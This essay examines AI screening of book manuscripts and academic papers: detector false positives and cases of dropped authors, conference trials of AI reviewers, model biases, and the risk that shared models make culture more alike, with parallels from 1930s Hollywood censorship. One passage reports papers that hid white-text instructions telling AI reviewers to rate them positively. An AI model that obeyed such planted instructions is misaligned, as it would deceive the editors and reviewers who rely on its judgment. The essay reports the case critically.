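An editor who asks a model only for summaries will decline most of the books whose summaries bore her, and she won't read a page of them, though she may feel she has kept the decision for herself.

Sorting submissions by synopsis would badly hurt the chances of *Low Water*, the invented novel about a girl whose brother is addicted to heroin. Its plot resembles that of many other novels, and an editor might want it for the way the girl tells the story, which a synopsis leaves out. A thriller with a clever premise would lose much less. Sorting this way therefore favours books that are easy to describe, though editors have always tended to favour those too, since they must pitch every book to their own sales staff.

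The summary may also be wrong. Nayeem and colleagues had models write synopses from film subtitles, and most were wrong. Models probably do better with novels, and an editorial assistant who skims 300 pages also makes mistakes.

### Detectors at the gate

AI-text detectors add another kind of triage. These classifiers use patterns such as sentence rhythm and how predictable the words are to estimate whether a model wrote a passage, but they don't measure how good the book is.

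Publishers have a commercial reason to care whether AI wrote a submission. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) explains that American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship. A publisher could therefore pay a large advance for a text that anybody may copy. Publishers also risk angering readers. Friedman told Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that agents and publishers are trying to work out how much AI help makes a book more likely to lose them money than make it.

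Several cases became public in 2026. *Author editor relationships in the age of AI* (2026) recounts that Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* from British booksellers because it suspected AI use. In July Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million, which Macmillan's Minotaur Books had won in an auction with fourteen bidders. He offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages, but his agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them and that parts of his account had changed. SmarterArticles describes this as a book that "failed to be provable", which underplays the changed account. That change is a reason to worry that has nothing to do with software.

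Jamir Nazir's story won a regional award in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers then found that Pangram, the AI detector most publishers use, scored it as 100% machine-written. The prize's organizers and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, stood by it and pointed out that detectors are imperfect.

### Eleven drafts

In November 2026 Sara O'Keefe, an agent at Andrew Nurnberg Associates in London, was offering publishers *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens about a woman who inherits a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. When O'Keefe had asked at the outset whether she used AI, the author said she had not. The agency's contract forbade using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the text through two detectors, Grammarly's and Winston AI's, and both classified them as human-written.

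Then a British publisher ran the manuscript through the paid version of Pangram and told O'Keefe that the result indicated machine-generated text. The same day, by her own account in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, she told the author that she could no longer represent her, suspended every pending deal and promised to undo those already agreed. The deals reportedly included a two-book German deal with Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026).

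Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She admits to using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denies using a language model for her prose. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), she says she also has handwritten notes and research. Entangled Text reports that she is taking legal advice.

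In the letter, O'Keefe describes "a significant question-mark" but doesn't claim that a machine wrote the novel. The letter gives no score and doesn't identify the passages, so outsiders can't judge whether Pangram flagged two paragraphs or twenty chapters. The Hollywood blacklist was somewhat similar, because employers dropped people over unproved accusations, though even a false accusation could at least be about something checkable, such as whether a person had joined a political party. The comparison also has limits because an agent is entitled to refuse machine-written books and may have been right about this one.

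Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues against the obvious reply to O'Keefe, that eleven drafts ought to count for something. A novelist who is stuck can load all her notes and drafts into a chatbot and ask it to repair a plot hole or fix the pacing, and the more such material she has, the better the result. Her final draft would then contain machine-written prose even though the earlier drafts were real. Drafts can also hurt a writer's case. After Thélyson Orélien's novel reached the longlist of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, his Canadian publisher dropped him because it found evidence of AI use in early versions.

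O'Keefe's reasoning is sound for the final draft, but it would be strange to ignore the other ten. Comparing the drafts should show whether the flagged passages developed sentence by sentence or appeared all at once. An agent could do that in a few days, and O'Keefe made her decision in one. An honest author has nothing to offer in their defense beyond drafts, notes and a denial.

### How often are detectors wrong?

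For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. People wrote all of them, so each should have scored close to zero.

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Articles scored above 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 0 of 10 |
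| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

The AI detector ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion as 66% AI-generated. Anyone who checks a manuscript with the first free tool in their search results could easily get a similar result.

Pangram correctly classified all ten human-written articles, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tool that wrongly flagged 26% of such articles would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. The articles were also news and advocacy rather than fiction, and because humans wrote all of them, the test couldn't show how much machine-written text each tool misses.

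The Guild argues that detectors can't distinguish a skilled writer of clear prose from a machine imitating one, because models learned from polished human writing. Its own test counts against that, since the detector Pangram correctly classified ten polished articles.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) provides better evidence. It compared detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. The passages included novel excerpts, news, blogs, reviews and CVs. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer. The other commercial tools did worse but were still useful.

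That test compared wholly human text with wholly machine-written text, but much of what publishers now receive falls between the two. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested about a dozen detectors on human writing that models had polished by different amounts. The detectors often flagged text that a model had barely changed, and they were poor at telling light polishing from heavy rewriting. An author who used a chatbot to smooth a few sentences could therefore get the same label as one who had it write the whole book.

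Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for machine text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of them machine-written. Those tools are now out of date, and Friedman complains, with some reason, that people still cite old results against Pangram. But a publisher that buys books from all over the world should want the test repeated on current detectors with fiction, and no good test of that kind seems to exist.

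How often a detector's flags are right depends heavily on the kind of prose it checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 debut novels contain a lot of machine-written text and that a detector catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 900, that adds four or five novels, and 95% of its flags are right. If lightly corrected prose raises that error rate to 5%, the detector wrongly flags 45 novels, and a third of the flagged authors did nothing wrong.

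How much of the book the detector flags also matters. Pangram marks suspect passages as well as judging the whole text. As with Eksmo's fragments, a long human-written book can easily set off one false alarm by chance, so a single flagged passage means little. Thirty flagged passages would be very unlikely to all be false alarms, unless something in the author's style keeps setting off the detector.

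### What detection is good for

Friedman makes the best case for detectors. In her view, the detector Pangram is reliable on long texts and is more likely to miss machine-written prose than to flag human writing, so a flag gives an editor a fair reason to ask how the author used AI. She thinks some agents and publishers no longer trust what writers say about their AI use, because a false denial is hard to disprove. A publisher may also reasonably want to check whether an author has kept a contractual promise not to use AI.

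The Authors Guild accepts that failing to catch a machine-written book can damage readers' trust. It asks publishers never to rely on detectors alone, to disclose their methods, to track their tools' accuracy and to give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. It regards cancelling a contract based on a detector alone as a material breach. As of October 2026, its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) also asked authors to be open about their own use of AI. No publicly known case has yet led to a lawsuit that would test the Guild's legal view. Friedman takes this as a hint that lawyers don't expect to win, though she also mentions the expense and how painful it would be for an author to hand over private files.

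Agents and publishers could avoid some of the damage by using the same tool at the start. O'Keefe's two detectors cleared the novel, but the publisher's flagged it after other firms had made offers. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, the literary scout Kelly Farber (2026) calls for collective action. But if the whole trade relies on Pangram, an author it misjudges has nowhere else to submit.

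In *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, Friedman (2026) expects the public cases to fade, because the scandals of 2026 concern books that publishers acquired before detectors were in common use. She is probably right, since publishers will increasingly scan manuscripts when they arrive. But the mistakes would continue out of public view. The trade press noticed Falade and Mertens because they had signed deals to lose. If a detector screens out a manuscript on arrival, its author gets a form rejection and will probably assume that the editor didn't like the book.

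Some authors have already told the Guild they are changing their style to avoid sounding like AI. This is a chilling effect on style rather than subject matter, and nobody has measured how common it is.

### What the conferences tried

Academic AI conferences have run the best experiments. They receive thousands of papers at once, collect several reviews of each in a few weeks, and often publish the reviews.

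The mildest use of a model is to advise the human reviewer, as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) did for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent reviewers private suggestions where a comment was vague, rude or mistaken about the paper. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and 73% did. The rest made their reviews about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who compared the versions blind found the new ones more informative. There was no statistically significant difference in acceptance rates between papers in the feedback group and the others. This suggests that a model confined to advising reviewers can make reviews more useful to authors but has little influence over what gets published.

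For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave each of nearly 23,000 papers one review written by a model and labelled as such. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and human reviewers still did their usual work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on technical accuracy and on suggestions for further research. People who answer surveys may like AI more than those who don't, and authors who received a harsh human review have a motive to prefer the one without a score. The result is still notable because the respondents know the subject.

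Neither conference let the model rank submissions, as triage requires. *The AI Scientist*, by Lu and colleagues (2024), tested this by having GPT-4o score 500 papers from an earlier ICLR and comparing its verdicts with the conference's decisions. The human benchmark came from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent several hundred papers to two separate committees. GPT-4o accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of those the first had rejected. But GPT-4o rejected 39% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the second committee.

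When two groups of experts judged the same papers, one group rejected about half of what the other accepted. A model that disagrees with editors 39% of the time on good papers may therefore be no worse than a different set of editors. Its errors are arguably the better kind for sorting a pile, since a person can still reject a weak paper that gets through, but a good paper rejected at this stage is lost. GPT-4o is far behind current models. It may also have seen some of the papers and their outcomes in training, which would make its results look better than they should.

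Many reviewers are already using AI without waiting for the results of such trials. Academic Jobs reports that 53% of peer reviewers were using AI tools by December 2025, according to a survey of 1,645 researchers by the journal publisher Frontiers. The makers of Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting as entirely machine-written. They gain from alarming numbers because they sell the detector, but the figure is consistent with what reviewers report about themselves.

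### Famous names and hidden messages

An author's name may affect how a model rates a submission. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) had a model evaluate economics papers while they varied the author's name and university, producing 27,090 evaluations of 9,030 versions. The model could tell good papers from weak ones, but it rated the same work higher when it was attributed to a renowned economist, a leading university or a man.

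Human reviewers can also be swayed by authors' names. At a 2017 conference on web search, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities. Software can easily hide a name, but this helps less when the model can recognize a novelist from her style or characters. Literary editors also mostly want to know who the author is, because a name sells books.

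Authors can also try to influence the model. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers with instructions hidden in white or tiny text, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. Hidden text is easy to strip out, but a covering letter written to match the model's known preferences would be harder to guard against.

### Do models prefer machine-written text?

Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive matched applications that differ in one respect. They collected product advertisements, scientific abstracts and film plot summaries written by people, and had a model write its own version of each from the same facts. Then they asked models which product, paper or film to choose. Both texts described the same thing, so only the presentation could affect the choice. The researchers showed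 each pair in both orders because models often favour the first option.

The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description. The machine might simply have written better, so the researchers also asked thirteen human research assistants to choose. The assistants showed the same preference for papers and films, but less strongly. The panel was small, and its members weren't editors. The models included GPT-4 and others of its time, and newer ones may behave differently. The texts were also short, and a preference among abstracts or blurbs may not carry over to the prose of a whole novel. But the finding is quite directly relevant to the synopsis and covering letter that an agent reads first.

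A small preference of this sort can have a large effect when an editor reads only the top of the pile. Suppose that the scores of human-written submissions and machine-polished ones follow bell curves of the same width, and that polishing adds $\delta$ standard deviations to the average. A polished submission then beats an unpolished one with probability

$$\Pr(\text{polished wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

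where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.3$ the polished one wins 58% of the time, which most people would hardly notice. But if half of the authors polish and the editor reads the best-scoring tenth, she reads 12.6% of the polished submissions and 7.4% of the others. An author who writes every word herself is then about 40% less likely to have an editor look at her work.

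The obvious response is to have a chatbot smooth the synopsis, and perhaps the first chapter, but a publisher with a detector may then reject the book for that. Writers generally don't know which publishers use a model to sort submissions, which use one to detect AI-written text, and whether any do both, so a writer submitting *Low Water* would have to guess whether her opening pages should sound more or less like a machine.

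## Do shared models make culture more alike?

Models could make books and films more alike in two independent ways. If many publishers screen manuscripts with the same model, any manuscript it rates poorly fails with all of them, and whole kinds of books may stop reaching shops. If many authors write with the same assistant, their manuscripts may resemble one another before any publisher sees them.

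The evidence on writing tools is more direct than the evidence on shared screening. Researchers have run experiments on writing tools with real prose, though mostly with short pieces. The work on shared screening consists of a theory, many measurements of how often models make the same mistake, and one large record of real decisions about job applicants. Nobody seems to have given the same manuscripts to several models and compared the rejections.

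### Ten publishers and one good novel

Suppose the author of a good novel, *Low Water*, sends it to ten publishers, each of which rejects good novels half the time. If ten readers judge it independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten publishers use the same model, and it always gives the same answer, the chance is one in two. Each publisher is equally accurate in both cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference.

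Most real situations lie in between, because some good novels are easier to misjudge than others. Suppose that each novel has its own chance *p* of rejection, the same at every publisher, and that *p* ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across good novels. Publishers still reject half of them on average. The chance that all ten refuse a novel is then

$$\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

which is about ninety times the figure for independent readers.

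To compare this with real models, it helps to express the overlap as a correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges are both wrong as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for identical ones. In the in-between case, two publishers both refuse a third of good novels, and the formula gives ρ = 1/3.

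### Why a better screener can lead to worse choices

Publishers who all use the same model to choose books can end up with worse books overall, even if the model is right more often than any publisher's own reader. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for employers hiring from one pool of candidates. They call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

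Their argument works for publishers too. Two publishers have the same three manuscripts, of which only one is any good. Each will buy one, and a coin toss decides who chooses first. Each can rely on its own reader or rent a model that is also available to its rival. These invented figures show where each tends to rank the good novel:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher's own reader | 50% | 30% | 20% |
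| The shared model | 55% | 25% | 20% |

If each publisher uses its own reader, the one that chooses first buys the good novel half the time. Otherwise it buys a dud, and the other publisher's reader has to choose between the good novel and the remaining dud. That reader picks the good novel if it ranked that novel first (50%), or second to the dud the first publisher bought (half of 30%), which makes 65%. One of the two therefore publishes the good novel 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5% of the time.

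If both publishers use the model, they work from the same ranking, and whoever chooses second takes the manuscript ranked second. The model ranks the good novel first 55% of the time and second 25% of the time, so one of them publishes it 80% of the time. The model is the better judge, but when it ranks the good novel last, both publishers pass it over because neither has a second opinion.

Both publishers will still rent the model. Each publisher's chance of getting the good novel depends on what its rival does:

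| | Rival uses its reader | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| You use your reader | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| You use the model | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The model is the better choice in both columns, so both adopt it and get 40% each instead of the 41.3% they could have had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

Their theorem covers readers of any accuracy. If two conditions hold, there is always a slightly better shared ranking that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival is a poorer judge.

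The loss from sharing a model is usually small. It is about 4% in one example, and in another, with three firms, quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the model is much better than the readers. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

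These models measure welfare as the total quality of the people hired, and assume there is one correct ranking of candidates. That assumption suits novels badly because readers want different things. If the shared model's mistakes all affect one kind of book, readers who like that kind lose nearly all of those books, even though average quality hardly changes.

### Does sharing shut out more books, or different ones?

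Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a serious objection to calculations like the one with ten publishers. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may be top of the list at the next, because the favourite has already taken the first firm's job.

That answers the worry about triage. If ten publishers have room for 200 novels between them, they will publish about 200 either way, and a shared model mainly changes which ones. It doesn't answer the worry about rules, because a publisher that screens for drug references refuses every book over its threshold, however many there are, and refusing one book doesn't make it more likely to accept the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed threshold would shut out more people under a shared algorithm,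 but they think it is unrealistic for hiring because it implies that the number of jobs changes. Eksmo's checks, however, do use a fixed threshold.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Publishers can use different models, so the effect on culture depends a lot on how often those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

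A screener usually decides yes or no, so two screeners who are wrong about the same case always agree. It is therefore more useful to measure how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable.

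Later measurements give correlations that can be used in the example of the ten publishers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model configurations to check labels for online shopping, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.34 between those of models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

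| Correlation between publishers' mistakes | Chance that all ten refuse a good novel | Where a similar figure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Fully independent readers |
| 0.2 | 4% | Human forecasters |
| 0.34 | 9% | Different model families in *SynthAVE* |
| 0.53 | 19% | One model family in *SynthAVE* |
| 0.77 | 34% | Three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| 1 | 50% | One shared model |

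The middle column assumes that novels' chances of rejection follow a beta distribution, and none of the correlations was measured on judgments of books. The column may also be too optimistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 leading models on open-ended mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of questions. A calculation that allowed for the correlation between models had predicted 2.3%.

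*Better Literary Translation* (2026) had four models score 12,000 literary translations. Their rankings agreed moderately, at 0.36 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on eleven qualities. Agreement was above 0.30 on the same scale for only one quality, elaboration. If both results hold more widely, models agree with one another about prose more than they agree with readers. This is a guess that ought to be tested, because the two studies used different texts and criteria.

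### What happened to real applicants

The largest record of real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played short computer games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its recommendations on 4 million applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. All the models drew on mostly the same games.

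On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, compared with the 3% or so expected if the decisions had been independent. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with an expected rate of roughly one in 6,000. The figure for four positions is more reliable, because only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them is about twenty people. By the method behind the table, the two rates correspond to a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3. Ten publishers whose decisions were that correlated would all reject the same good novel about 4% to 8% of the time.

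Applicants could improve their chances by applying more often. When Bommasani and colleagues ran a sample of applicants through nearly 500 of the models, each applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant needed about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of passing at least one, while 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

Language models may overlap more than those older systems. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models from different companies pairs of invented job applicants and asked which one to call back. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models was 5.6% before post-training, the stage in which a company teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well, and 17.3% afterwards. The share would be 1% if each model chose by an independent coin toss, and it is 18% in the in-between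 case above.

Much of that agreement was justified, because the trained models also matched skills to jobs better. But they became harsher on older applicants, and 20% of applicants over 40 were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The ten models were fairly small open models, but the result is still a concern for publishers, because training meant to improve a model's judgement also made models from rival companies more alike and gave them a shared prejudice against older applicants.

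### What writing tools do to stories

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a well-known early experiment in which some writers received story ideas from an LLM and others received none. Independent readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more like one another.

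As in the problem of the two publishers, each writer gains by using the tool, but the collection gets less varied. In a University of Exeter announcement, the two researchers warn that writers who learn that AI-inspired work is rated more highly will have a reason to use AI more.

A writing tool can also pull its users towards one culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both content and style. With 118 people the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect from a model trained largely on Western text.

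Later research mostly agrees that AI makes writing style more uniform, but agrees less about content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers at a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews the controlled experiments and finds "partial support" for the claim that AI makes writing more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote less varied argumentative essays when they used a model. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people's ideas converged even though each person felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues found, across 880,000 texts, that LLMs made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. Their finding on content is the closest to a null result among these studies, and it matters here because a novel's themes are part of its content.

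There are signs of the same drift outside the laboratory. People who write in English as a second language usually leave traces of their first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that these traces have weakened in research abstracts since LLMs arrived. They weakened much further when one model rewrote all the abstracts, but the paper treats that result as an upper limit because real researchers use different tools and use them selectively. A journal editor may welcome the loss of these traces, but in a novel they could be the best thing about the prose.

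The experiments measure only how similar a few hundred pieces are, so they don't show that readers now have less to choose from. Stories can become more alike on average while the whole range widens, if the tools also bring in people who would never have written a book. This is a real possibility, because self-published titles in America have multiplied and Doshi and Hauser found that weaker writers benefited most. To test it, a study would have to measure the variety of everything on sale.

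The two routes could also reinforce each other. The models in Laurito's experiments preferred machine-written synopses, so an author who expects a model to read her synopsis has a reason to have a model write it.

### Do human gatekeepers share tastes too?

Shared models do make culture more alike, but people also make the same mistakes as one another. Hedden and Raghavan attribute this to a shared culture and its prejudices, and they cite research showing that recruiters overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Publishers also follow fashions, and for two decades every major Hollywood studio sent its scripts to one office.

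But people's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. The human forecasters had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and the second NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found the pattern of rejections that independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters deliberately made the applications equally attractive, which gave employers little to agree about.

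The reply that human editors also share tastes is strongest against moderate uses of AI. Ten publishers using models from ten companies, with a correlation of around 0.34, might be only a little more uniform than ten human editors from the same social circle. If all ten used the same model, they would be more uniform than shared taste could plausibly make human editors.

### Can publishers ask a model for variety?

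A publisher can tell a model to favour unusual books, which would presumably change its recommendations. But if every publisher gives similar instructions to the same model, their choices all shift in the same direction. The 0.53 correlation in *SynthAVE* was between configurations of one model family, and *SynthAVE* found that adding a new prompt did little compared with adding a new family. Wu and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that neither new prompts nor more randomness restored variety to the code a model wrote. The results may be different for essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) says that no earlier study had examined how prompting affects the similarity of the writing.

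Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than it seems to. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgments. According to their formula, much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family doesn't necessarily improve.

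Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling many judges into one shared score. In their simulations, the pooled score chose slightly better candidates than separate judges did, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse than either. But they assumed the judges' errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLMs carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel beat its best member on only one of three sets of questions, by 0.2 percentage points.

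A publisher could get more variety by giving the model something its rivals don't have, such as its editors' notes on books they loved. Hedden and Raghavan think competition will encourage this, since a firm can profit from good candidates that everyone else has missed. That is plausible for a literary press looking for undervalued manuscripts. The incentive fails when publishers screen for legal risk, because a Russian publisher who prints what the others refuse may be fined rather than gain readers. It can also fail in an ordinary market, as in the example with two publishers, where a firm that went back to using its own reader would do slightly worse.

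### Ways round the gate

An author rejected by every publisher can publish the book herself, while an independent film producer in 1935 could release a rejected film only by giving up the best theatres. Self-publishing is a strong reply to the claim that shared models could silence a writer. It would not stop shared writing tools from making books more alike, because self-published authors use them too.

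Even when a book is available, readers may still see less variety, because they have to find it among millions. Online shops rank what they sell, and a ranking that learns from past sales can place a good book too low before enough people have tried it. Hedden and Raghavan modelled this with two options of unknown quality. Each customer picks whichever has done better so far, so a good option with an unlucky start may never be picked again. Customers were more likely to settle on the worse option when they all learned from one shared record than when separate groups each kept their own.

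Large platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing people some unproven items, and customers with unusual tastes also reduce it without meaning to. Hedden and Raghavan think this considerably weakens the objection. For books, the objection would be weaker still if shops published how often they try out unknown titles.

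## Who ends up controlling the screening?

If ten publishers share a model, whoever controls it has a say in what all ten publish. People have long competed for this influence over screening bodies, and the history of film and comics suggests four ways to get it. A group can write the rules, choose the staff who apply them, own the distribution channel that makes refusals effective, or threaten a boycott.

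If the favoured group wrote the rule, the rule will justify every decision, so checking decisions against it won't reveal that the group has captured the screening. It is then more useful to ask who lost work under the rule and whether its stated purpose required that.

### What the bishops and the studios each got

Catholics used three of the four methods on Hollywood. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit, and Martin Quigley, a Catholic layman who published a film trade paper, wrote the Production Code. Joseph Breen, also a Catholic, applied it from 1934. The bishops organized the boycott through the National Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. Between seven and nine million people signed the pledge, many of them not Catholics, according to American Heritage's *Hollywood Cleans Up Its Act*.

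Cinema attendance fell across the country, but the Depression had already been reducing it for years. The better evidence of the Catholic boycott's effect is from Philadelphia, where box-office takings fell by about 40% after the cardinal forbade Catholics to see any film. Protestant groups had campaigned against Hollywood for much longer but achieved much less, probably because they had no comparable organization.

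The arrangement was more like a bargain than a takeover, because the studios also got what they wanted. They had adopted the Code to keep governments out, and in 1938 *Fortune* reported that the surviving state censors rarely caused the industry trouble. Tougher enforcement also helped the studios avoid a federal attack on their business practices for a few years, according to *Competition over Collaboration* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The bishops don't seem to have fully trusted Breen's office, since the Legion kept rating films itself.

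Independent producers had no part in that bargain but had to satisfy the same rules as the large studios, which ran the association and owned the theatres that made its seal valuable. When the Justice Department sued in 1938, it alleged that the studios used the Code to hold back competitors. Ownership clearly gave the studios an advantage, but that doesn't prove that Breen's staff were harsher on independents' scripts. A researcher could check by comparing the number of demands per script for independents and studios in the association's surviving letters.

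### How much say did Nazi Germany have?

In the summer of 1932, before Hitler took power, Germany adopted a rule, known as Article 15, that let it refuse import permits to film companies that harmed its prestige. The rule covered films that a company distributed anywhere in the world, so a studio could lose its German business over a film it released only in other countries.

Georg Gyssling, whom Germany appointed consul in Los Angeles in 1933, tried to use this power on *Captured*, a Warner Bros. prisoner-of-war film. He demanded many cuts, and the studio agreed to them but released the film in America with many of the scenes untouched. Berlin then blocked *Captured* and also the musical *42nd Street*.

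The historian Ben Urwand argues in *The Collaboration* (2013) that studios and Nazi officials worked together throughout the 1930s. According to Harvard Magazine's *Collaboration between Hitler and Hollywood Documented by Harvard's Urwand* (2013), his main discovery was that the consul reported agreed cuts to Berlin, which then sent diplomats in other countries to local cinemas to check that they had been made. Urwand also found that the studios agreed to dismiss most of their Jewish salesmen in Germany, and that they jointly blocked *The Mad Dog of Europe*, a proposed film about the persecution of the Jews.

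Thomas Doherty, whose *Hollywood and Hitler* came out the same year, agrees that studios altered films to protect their German sales. He objects to the word "collaboration", which suggests the wartime governments that served the Nazis. Columbia University Press' *Thomas Doherty and the Debate over Hollywood and Hitler* (2013) quotes him calling Louis B. Mayer, the head of MGM, a "greedhead" but no Quisling. Urwand replies that the word is in the letters, but the German term he translates, *Zusammenarbeit*, is also the ordinary word for working together, so its use does little to settle the dispute.

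They also disagree about who applied the pressure, which matters more here. In Doherty's account, Breen pushed harder than Gyssling. The Code required film-makers to represent other nations "fairly", and Breen used that clause to cut anti-Nazi material, sometimes after a letter from Gyssling but more often on his own initiative. The Nation's *Hollywood, Hitler and Harvard* adds that studios also cut films for the British, the French and the Japanese. It also reports that two leading Jewish organizations urged the studios not to make films about Hitler, because they feared Americans would blame Jews for another war. Urwand answers that the studios had created Breen's office and could have replaced him.

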